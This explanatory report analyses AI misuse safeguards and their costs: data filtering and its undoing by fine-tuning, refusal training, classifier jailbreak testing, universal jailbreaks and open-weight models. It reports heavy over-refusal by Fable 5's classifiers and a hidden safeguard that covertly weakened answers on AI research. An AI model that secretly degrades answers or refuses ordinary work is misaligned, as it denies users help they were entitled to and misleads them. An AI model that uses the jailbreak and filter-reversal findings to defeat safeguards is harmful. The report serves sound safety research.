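In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was pornographic. More than 20 other states later passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest such site, added a check in Louisiana, where the state's system shared only that a visitor was over 18. In almost all the other states, where the checks were more intrusive, Pornhub blocked everyone. XVideos, a large competitor based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

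Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google data on how often people in each state searched for particular terms. They estimated what searches would have looked like without an age-verification law by using states that had no such law but whose earlier searches had followed a similar pattern, a method called synthetic control. They registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, then repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices of data and model.

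Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, services that can make a visitor appear to be in another state, rose by 23.6%. More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first month, perhaps because people need to find a VPN only once. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same three percentages.

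The two larger percentages are measured from different baselines, so they do not show what share of Pornhub's visitors went to XVideos. They also measure searches, not visits, although searches had tracked visits to the two sites fairly closely. The 51% does not measure how many people refused to show identification, because in most of the states Pornhub gave them no way to show it.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured displacement more directly. They used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 internet users who had installed tracking software on their devices. Google's data place a VPN user wherever the VPN appears to be, but these records kept the user's real location. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites before the restrictions:

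- 50 hours were on sites that never complied, and stayed there
- 30 hours continued on complying sites, apparently through VPNs
- 10 hours moved from complying to non-complying sites
- 10 hours stopped

The restrictions therefore affected about 50 of the 100 hours, and about 40 of those 50 continued in some form. This 80% matches the figure assumed for misuse in the previous section's worked example only by coincidence. Brown and colleagues could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on complying sites. Their records also exclude private browsing and cover only adults, although the laws aim to protect children. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may well be similar.

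To find out how many people give up when a site does offer a check, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, recruited 1,635 adults for what looked like a study of R-rated film clips. Participants first had to prove their age to a company that the researchers had invented. The researchers chose the method for each participant at random:

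| Method | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a face scan | 51% |
| Government identity document | 23–27% |
| Identity document plus a check that the person is present | 18% |

Promises to use the data only for the age check, or to delete it afterwards, made no significant difference. Participants may not have believed them, or it may have been the effort that put them off. They also had little reason to persist, since the company was unfamiliar and they would miss only a few film clips. People who rely on a service for their work would presumably tolerate more. Still, the worked example assumed that an identity check would drive away 3% of users, and the true figure could be many times higher for new users with little at stake.

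### How far the comparison with AI goes

Many AI users can switch to another provider, as Amazon's customers could, so the password studies suggest that AI companies will use light checks even where the danger is high. Florêncio and Herley could infer that Amazon's lax rule was good enough because Amazon or its customers would have suffered from break-ins. Similarly, banks have to refund stolen money, and people notice when they lose an email account. It is harder to infer that an AI company's light checks are good enough, because AI misuse mostly harms outsiders, and the company could keep an inadequate policy for years without being hurt by it.

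Card authentication and two-step login keep out strangers who pretend to be the customer, but someone misusing AI may be the customer and can pass an identity check using their real name. Banks' checks on new customers and DNA suppliers' screening of orders are closer comparisons, because they protect people other than the customer and the company.

The age-check laws show how easily users switch when one large company restricts access and another does not. Attackers who use AI might switch less, because adult sites are close substitutes for one another, while the strongest AI model may have no equal for a particular task. But an attacker who expects to make money may put more effort into switching than someone looking for a video, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how much AI misuse would move to other models.

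Europe's payment rule spread partly because the buyer's bank could reject the payment if a shop ignored the rule. American states had no similar way to make a website in the Czech Republic comply with their laws. A company that serves an AI model over the internet depends on payment firms and computing suppliers, and a government could require them to enforce a rule. There is no such intermediary once a user has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it at home.

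## Data filtering: removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer that filters its training data does not need a bank or a government to enforce anything afterwards. If dangerous information was never learned in training, it is still missing after a user downloads the model. A jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block, can also extract much less dangerous information from a filtered model.

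### From a pile of papers to a trained model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They first defined the knowledge to remove, using 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to bioweapons, such as virus engineering, as a fairly harmless stand-in. They used another 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep.

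Training data can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the second step has to use little compute per document. A language model picked out technical terms from the papers, and 6,178 remained after some were removed. A simple program then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. About 92% of documents were not flagged and needed no further checks.

In a test on a mixture of papers and web pages, the word list found 98% of the target documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. The third step therefore uses a stronger model to check the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples and used it to score how likely each flagged document was to be a target document. They discarded every flagged document that scored above about 1%, keeping only those the classifier rated as almost certainly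 harmless.

The developer then deletes the documents that fail and replaces them with other text. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (word fragments), so that a filtered model would not do worse simply because it had trained on less. In the final stage of training, which uses higher-quality text, they replaced deleted documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

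Finally, the developer trains the model from scratch and tests it. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters. Always picking the longest answer in the standard multiple-choice test for dangerous knowledge would score 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. So they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version of the test that did not show the model the options. Other tests covered general knowledge, reading and common sense.

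### What the filtered models no longer knew

The table gives the average scores for an unfiltered model and two filtered ones.

| Filter | Documents removed, main training | Documents removed, final stage | Biothreat questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list, plus the classifier in the final stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 30.4% | 57.9% |

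Both filters reduced the model's biothreat score, measured above the level of guessing, by about two-thirds. General ability hardly changed, and differences of a point or two probably mean little. However, the unfiltered model knew little about biothreats, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the standard biothreat test.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) got a weaker result with a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The filter cut their model's score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its margin over random guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere. A stricter threshold removes more, but they found that too strict a filter mainly damages legitimate chemistry and biology.

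They also tried adding a second check by a much larger model. That model had been the best of their classifiers at sorting sample documents, but adding it raised the harmful score slightly. The samples were synthetic and may not have resembled real training data. A developer may therefore not find out that its filter is poor until it has trained a model on the filtered data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer might then have to retrain from scratch. They also cite OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective.

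Deleting whole documents may discard a long, useful page because of a few sentences on the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model could still read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced the tokens, so the model could neither read them nor learn to predict them.

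Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they blanked out the medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Blanking out tokens made the model slightly worse at biology but did not affect less related subjects.

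The filtering method also affects refusals. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on data with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. If larger models behave the same way, removing whole documents could add friction for ordinary users.

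*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. Someone could misuse such a model to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and had almost no effect on how well they predicted non-viral ones.

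Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations between the smallest size and the largest. Filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins, but only 36% on viral ones. The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models had been best at, while in the largest model filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza.

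Rathi and Radford also found that filtering worked better in larger models. But both studies used models far smaller than those companies sell, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

### A cost that few customers notice

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their full two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. It added proportionally more machine time, taking about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, compared with about five days on 128 chips for one training run. But a developer filters the data before launch and can reuse it for its next model, whereas a classifier that screens requests adds to the developer's costs every time a customer types a question. Filtering also drives away almost no customers, so a developer can justify it even if most of the harm it is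 meant to prevent would fall on others.

The few customers who do lose something, such as virologists and vaccine developers, may not realise it, because a filtered model may answer without indicating that it lacks the relevant information. Some answers from Rathi and Radford's filtered models were fluent but completely false. Customers also cannot easily check what a developer has removed. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about O'Brien and colleagues' project, some companies said in 2025 that they filtered data for safety, but none described their methods.

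A developer that hosts its own model could give specialists back some of the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only, and other researchers are working on training methods that would let a developer give different users different capabilities.

### How much further training undoes a filter

Tamper resistance is how much work it takes to undo a safeguard by further training of the model. It matters most for open-weight models.

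O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit-breaking, which adjusts the finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens from the biothreat papers, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of earlier methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filter's protection, but even that quickly undid circuit-breaking, so a customer could remove that safeguard by accident.

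Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for deleting documents when they compared filtering with a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. In their largest models, restoring the medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document deletion as after suppression, and 13 times as many if they had blanked out tokens instead.

The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is no great barrier and suspect that the real obstacle is obtaining the text. The harmless papers and test questions they used were part of a collection that cost its creators over $200,000, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this difficulty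 would delay a determined attacker.

For protein models, most of the relevant viral sequences are public, so a lack of data wouldn't stop someone from reversing the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's ability to predict viral sequences with $47 to $79 worth of computing. Even someone without viral data could recover part of what the filter removed. When they fine-tuned the filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of the original gap in predictions for viral proteins.

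Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, needed much less text to undo a filter. They removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Training it on some 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, was then enough to make it predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood about 3,000 times as much text, but their study tested the model on factual questions rather than text prediction. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it learns the facts in them.

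Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the documents they had removed. These extra steps did little damage to the model's general ability. Undoing the combined protection took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing the filter alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on.

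The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to tamper with. In the protein study, undoing the filter took more resources as model size increased. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, filtering alone took slightly fewer tokens to undo in larger models, and only the strengthened version became harder to undo.

### When the user supplies the text

Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit-breaking prevented this and worked better than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

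The model may not add much if the user has to find the right paper first. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about models with search tools, since the user could do the same search without the model. That seems too reassuring if the user would not know what to look for. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without that background might also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

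### Which kinds of misuse filtering suits

Models seem to learn to find software flaws as they learn to program in general. Anthropic has tried to limit this skill with milder methods than filtering. It experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities during training, according to ITPro, and later chose not to give Claude Opus 5 training aimed at cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reported that Opus 5's security skills rose anyway as the model became more capable overall. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, the company's most capable model at the time.

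Opus 5 was much worse at turning those flaws into working exploits, with 4 successes to Mythos 5's 13. Anthropic presented this gap as deliberate, according to SecurityWeek. Withholding the training may well have contributed to the gap, but it is hard to say how much because Mythos 5 was the stronger model anyway. Anthropic also blocked requests for exploits in Opus 5, so it evidently did not rely on the model's lack of skill.

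Filtering would go further, but it would probably delete bug reports, security fixes and other text that a good coding assistant needs. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem.

Filtering also does little about a model's habits, such as abusive language or a willingness to help with anything. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. They suspect that precise facts come from few documents, while habits can emerge from almost any text. An experiment in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* fits this explanation, although it concerned fine-tuning data. Deleting the 10% of documents most closely linked to a behaviour worked no better than deleting 10% at random, except for refusals.

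Filtering is therefore best suited to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where an attacker needs precise facts that few paying customers will miss. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field has worked better than removing a niche topic, but this also removes more of the knowledge that legitimate researchers use. The extra protection can be modest. In one of the protein models, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives deleted 42 times as many entries as removing only those from viruses that infect humans, for about 1.6 times the effect.

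Data filtering is poorly suited to preventing fraud, harassment and propaganda, because they require little more than fluent writing and some understanding of people. A developer cannot remove those abilities from a model it hopes to sell.

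## Refusals and classifiers: how false alarms turn into lost users

A developer that cannot remove an ability from its model can still try to stop people from using that ability for harm. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and run a classifier to block what the model fails to refuse. Both safeguards sometimes stop legitimate users by mistake.

### What refusal training stops

Refusal training happens after a model has learned from its main training data. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests and pairs each one with the answer it wants, which for a harmful request is a refusal. It then adjusts the model's parameters until the model tends to answer the same way. Alternatively, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly.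 If those people favour caution, the main model may also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak can still extract it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With refusal training alone, 86% succeeded. Adding classifiers cut that to 4.4%. The researchers had discarded attempts that failed even on a model without refusal training, so the 86% is not the success rate for ordinary harmful requests.

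In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind that announcement, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also tested prompts written by people Anthropic had paid to attack the system. About 16% of a sample worked on a model with no refusal training, and about 14% on one with it. A classifier that screened requests reduced this to 2%, and a second one that screened answers reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training understandably stopped few of these prompts, because the attackers had written them to get past it. Refusal training presumably does much better against people who simply ask.

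Refusal training is also awkward to correct. If a model refuses too many pharmacists, the developer has to train it again and check that nothing else has changed. A classifier is a separate program, so the developer can adjust it without changing the main model.

### How a classifier decides

Anthropic bases its classifiers on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes thousands of sample requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers vary the samples' language and wording. They train the classifiers on these samples and on additional harmless requests, which helps keep false positives down.

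The classifier scores each request or answer for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. In the 2025 version, the classifier for answers updated its score after every token, so it could cut an answer off partway through, and users could start reading before the whole answer had been checked.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because legitimate and harmful requests can get similar scores. Suppose a classifier screens a million legitimate chemistry questions and 100 requests for help with a weapon. At a high threshold, it might block 80 of the harmful requests and 500 of the legitimate ones. At a lower threshold, it might block 95 harmful requests but also 10,000 legitimate ones. The developer would stop 15 more harmful requests but create 9,500 more false positives. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so only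 a better classifier can reduce both.

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by limiting friction first. They ruled out any threshold that raised false positives by more than half a percentage point on a public collection of longer conversations, and set looser limits for two other collections. From the remaining thresholds, they picked the ones that caught the most jailbreaks.

### False alarms at the scale of a billion exchanges

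An earlier prototype without such a limit withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The table shows how many refusals four Anthropic systems would produce over a billion exchanges, assuming each system's refusal rate applies to single exchanges.

| System | Subject it blocked | Refusals | Over a billion exchanges |
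|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 44% | 440 million |
| Improved version, 2025 | The same four kinds of weapon | 1.74% | 17.4 million |
| Improved version, 2025 | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 3.8 million extra |
| January 2026 version | The same four kinds of weapon | 0.05% | 500,000 |

The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals is an uncertain estimate. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic noted that it was not statistically significant.

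Nearly all of these refusals would be mistakes, because so few people ask for help with weapons. Suppose 10,000 of the billion exchanges were real attempts and the classifier caught 95% of them. Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, only 9,500 of the 500,000 refusals, or about 2%, would have stopped an attacker.

Suppose the hypothetical developer from the earlier worked example has 10 million users, each with 100 exchanges a year, for a total of a billion. If false positives fell evenly, about a third of users would meet at least one in a year at the 0.38% rate, and about one in twenty at the 0.05% rate. If one false positive in 100 made someone leave, which is a guess, the developer would lose 38,000 users at the higher rate and 5,000 at the lower. At the example's yearly margin of $200 per user, those losses would come to $7.6 million and $1 million. In practice, false positives don't fall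 evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The developer must also pay for the computing that classifiers use. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the hypothetical developer spent $500 million a year running its model, they would add almost $119 million, many times what it lost through departing users. So a developer might have hesitated to use the 2025 classifiers even if they had never annoyed anyone. Classifiers that added 1% would add $5 million.

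### Making the classifiers cheaper

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier version's compute requirements and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They made three main changes.

They replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without the request. The combined classifier caught more jailbreaks but cost 50% more to run.

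To reduce the compute needed, they arranged the checks in two stages. The first check uses little compute and screens every exchange, then passes suspicious ones to a better check that uses more. Because the first check doesn't block anything by itself, it can be oversensitive without bothering users.

Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a small formula that uses numbers the main model already computes as it works. If a is the list of those numbers at one point in the text, the probe's score is

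σ(w · a + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For an openly available 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

A probe that reacted to single words would raise many false alarms, so the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. They also penalised confident mistakes on harmless text especially heavily, because one false alarm cuts off the rest of an answer.

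In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with a larger classifier's. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic. At those rates, over a billion exchanges, the probe would pass on 55 million and the system would block 500,000. If the probe were used alone at the same threshold, it would block all 55 million.

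The researchers compared the successive designs. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
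| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct when measured from 0.38%. But the older design in this comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final design refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Its clearest advantage was its low computing overhead, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% on traffic to the larger Claude Opus 4.

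### How long the safeguards hold

A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests about a subject. It worries developers more than a jailbreak that works once by luck, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

Anthropic opened its 2025 classifiers to the public for a week that February. During the week, 339 participants who passed at least one of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on attacks. The safeguards held for five days. Then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company left the classifiers unchanged throughout and told participants which answers had succeeded, so the test was easier than a real attack would be.

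The 2026 version resisted attack better. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, but found only one serious jailbreak and no universal one. The last figure in the table's jailbreak column depends on that one jailbreak, so the improvement from 9 to 5 per million could easily be chance. Experts outside the paid programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the previous design, though only with much effort and automated tools.

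Hours of testing are a poor measure of a safeguard's strength unless one knows who did the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its staff had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. They also compared two models released six months apart. An expert broke one in 10 minutes with a method that was already public, while the other took more than seven hours and a new method. That is about 40 times as long, but still less than one working day. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

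In February 2026, the institute announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so attackers may not need to spend as many hours doing the work themselves. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that outsiders had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of paid testing, but that the institute had made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice them before anyone uses them widely.

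Some developers' models are much easier to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's tools. In July 2026, its researchers found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost at more than $14,000. The cost was under $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for Grok on cyberattacks alone.

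Friction doesn't easily explain this gap. FAR.AI found that other companies were already using defences against every weakness it identified. If a company can block weapons requests while refusing one exchange in 2,000, fear of annoying customers is a weak reason not to. The companies with weaker safeguards may not have wanted to pay for the engineering, or may have expected to bear little of the harm. An attacker whom one company blocks can switch to a model with weaker safeguards, so part of the benefit of Anthropic's work is lost.

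### Fable 5 and the cost of a wide margin

With Fable 5, Anthropic accepted far more friction than its classifier research had aimed for. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. With a wider margin, the classifiers catch more harmful requests that look almost innocent, and a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

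The classifiers sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, and both security workers and other customers complained. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the model was refusing harmless questions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman. At the end of June, Anthropic added another classifier, which helped end a US government order against the model but flagged routine coding even more often.

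*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports independent test results that show how unevenly the friction fell. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, found that Opus answered about 8% of the tasks in the firm's general index. Vals AI, another testing firm, found that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

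Vals AI also scored Fable twice, once with Opus answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures barely lowered Fable's overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. A scientist whose software received only error messages might have cancelled, even though a customer who judged Fable by its average score would hardly have noticed the classifiers.

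Sending a request to Opus is less disruptive than refusing it, but the user still gets a weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. When the classifiers handed a task to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led Fable by one percentage point on the tasks Fable handled alone and by two points overall. The difference is small, but it gave customers with this kind of work another reason to choose a competitor.

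There is no public count of how many customers left. Anthropic evidently expected complaints but released the model anyway, because improving the classifiers first would have delayed it by weeks or months. A delay would have lost the company sales to everyone, whereas a wide safety margin mainly lost it sales to biologists and security workers. This fits the commercial explanation reasonably well, though Anthropic also believed that Fable could help someone make a biological weapon.

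### Why Anthropic hid one safeguard

Fable 5's concealed safeguard, which weakened answers to suspected work on frontier AI development, was also an attempt to release quickly with few false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) records the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for its limits, so it has to be robust. Anthropic argued that it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner.

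The argument makes some sense as engineering, because a narrow safeguard may be enough if an attacker can't tell when it has acted.

Having few false positives doesn't help much if each one does more damage than an open refusal would. Legitimate users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints that help it find false positives.

The safeguard drew more criticism because it targeted AI development. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objecting that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Unlike a safeguard against weapons, which doesn't obviously help the company that imposes it, one against AI development could hold back the company's competitors. When Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible, it said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize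 for not getting the balance right." Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. In the company's tests, it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model than the old classifier did, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

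Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from inside and outside experts. It then used the new constitution to produce training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic wanted to move the boundary closer to the dangerous material by teaching the classifier finer distinctions, instead of just raising the threshold. Users could now ask Fable to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

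The change did much less for professional biologists. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Better classifiers may not solve this, because the same work can be both valuable and dangerous. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research into the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

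The 85% figure also measures only friction. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no comparable figure for the misuse it might miss. Without both numbers, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a smaller safety margin.

### Where content checks are nearly frictionless

Classifiers cause little friction when the forbidden subject is narrow and few customers need it for their work. Teachers, pharmacists and most industrial chemists, for example, can work for years without asking how to make nerve gas. In the 2025 tests, a classifier that covered only chemical weapons caused less than a quarter as many refusals as one that covered four kinds of weapon. Better engineering then cut the broader classifier's refusal rate to 0.05%, but it still covered only a small part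 of science. When Anthropic extended its checks to nearly all of biology, engineering could not keep biologists from noticing them.

The UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other harmful purposes than for biological misuse. It suggested that developers can more easily defend a subject with few legitimate uses, because strong safeguards there interfere less with beneficial work. It also found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, and hardly at all on how capable the model is.

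Cybersecurity is a bad subject for content checks by this standard, because paying customers want help with much of the same work as attackers. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list sorting cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is prohibited and has little use in defence. But the next category, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing and writing exploits, which Anthropic describes as part of security professionals' daily work. Fable's classifiers were meant to block everything in that category. They also blocked a large share of the lower-risk category as a safety margin, though Anthropic did not consider it very concerning.

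Anthropic explained that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who does the work and whether they have permission. It therefore planned to keep blocking this work until it had better ways to give access only to people it trusted.

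## Open-weight models: which safeguards survive a download

Anthropic can reserve exploit writing for people it trusts because it runs its models on its own computers. A developer that publishes its model's weights, or parameters, gives the same abilities to everyone with suitable hardware. Most of the safeguards described so far then stop working.

### What remains after the download

| Safeguard | What remains once the weights are public |
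|---|---|
| Identity checks, monitoring, usage limits | Nothing on a private copy; a company that hosts the model may impose its own |
| Classifier | Optional; whoever runs the model decides whether to run the classifier too |
| Refusal training | Works until someone trains it away |
| Data filtering | Works until someone finds the missing material and trains the model on it |
| Updates and withdrawal | The developer can publish a safer version but cannot delete the old one |

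A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but removing it is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Most attackers don't need to spend even that, because other people publish "uncensored" versions of popular open models. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, because an attacker also needs suitable text to teach the model what was left out.

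The power to withdraw a model matters most in an emergency. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Developers cannot switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

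### Why developers publish weights

The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It published the model's weights that month. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that publishing the weights lets Moonshot spread its model on computers that other companies have bought. This strategy especially appeals to Chinese developers because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and direct access to K3.

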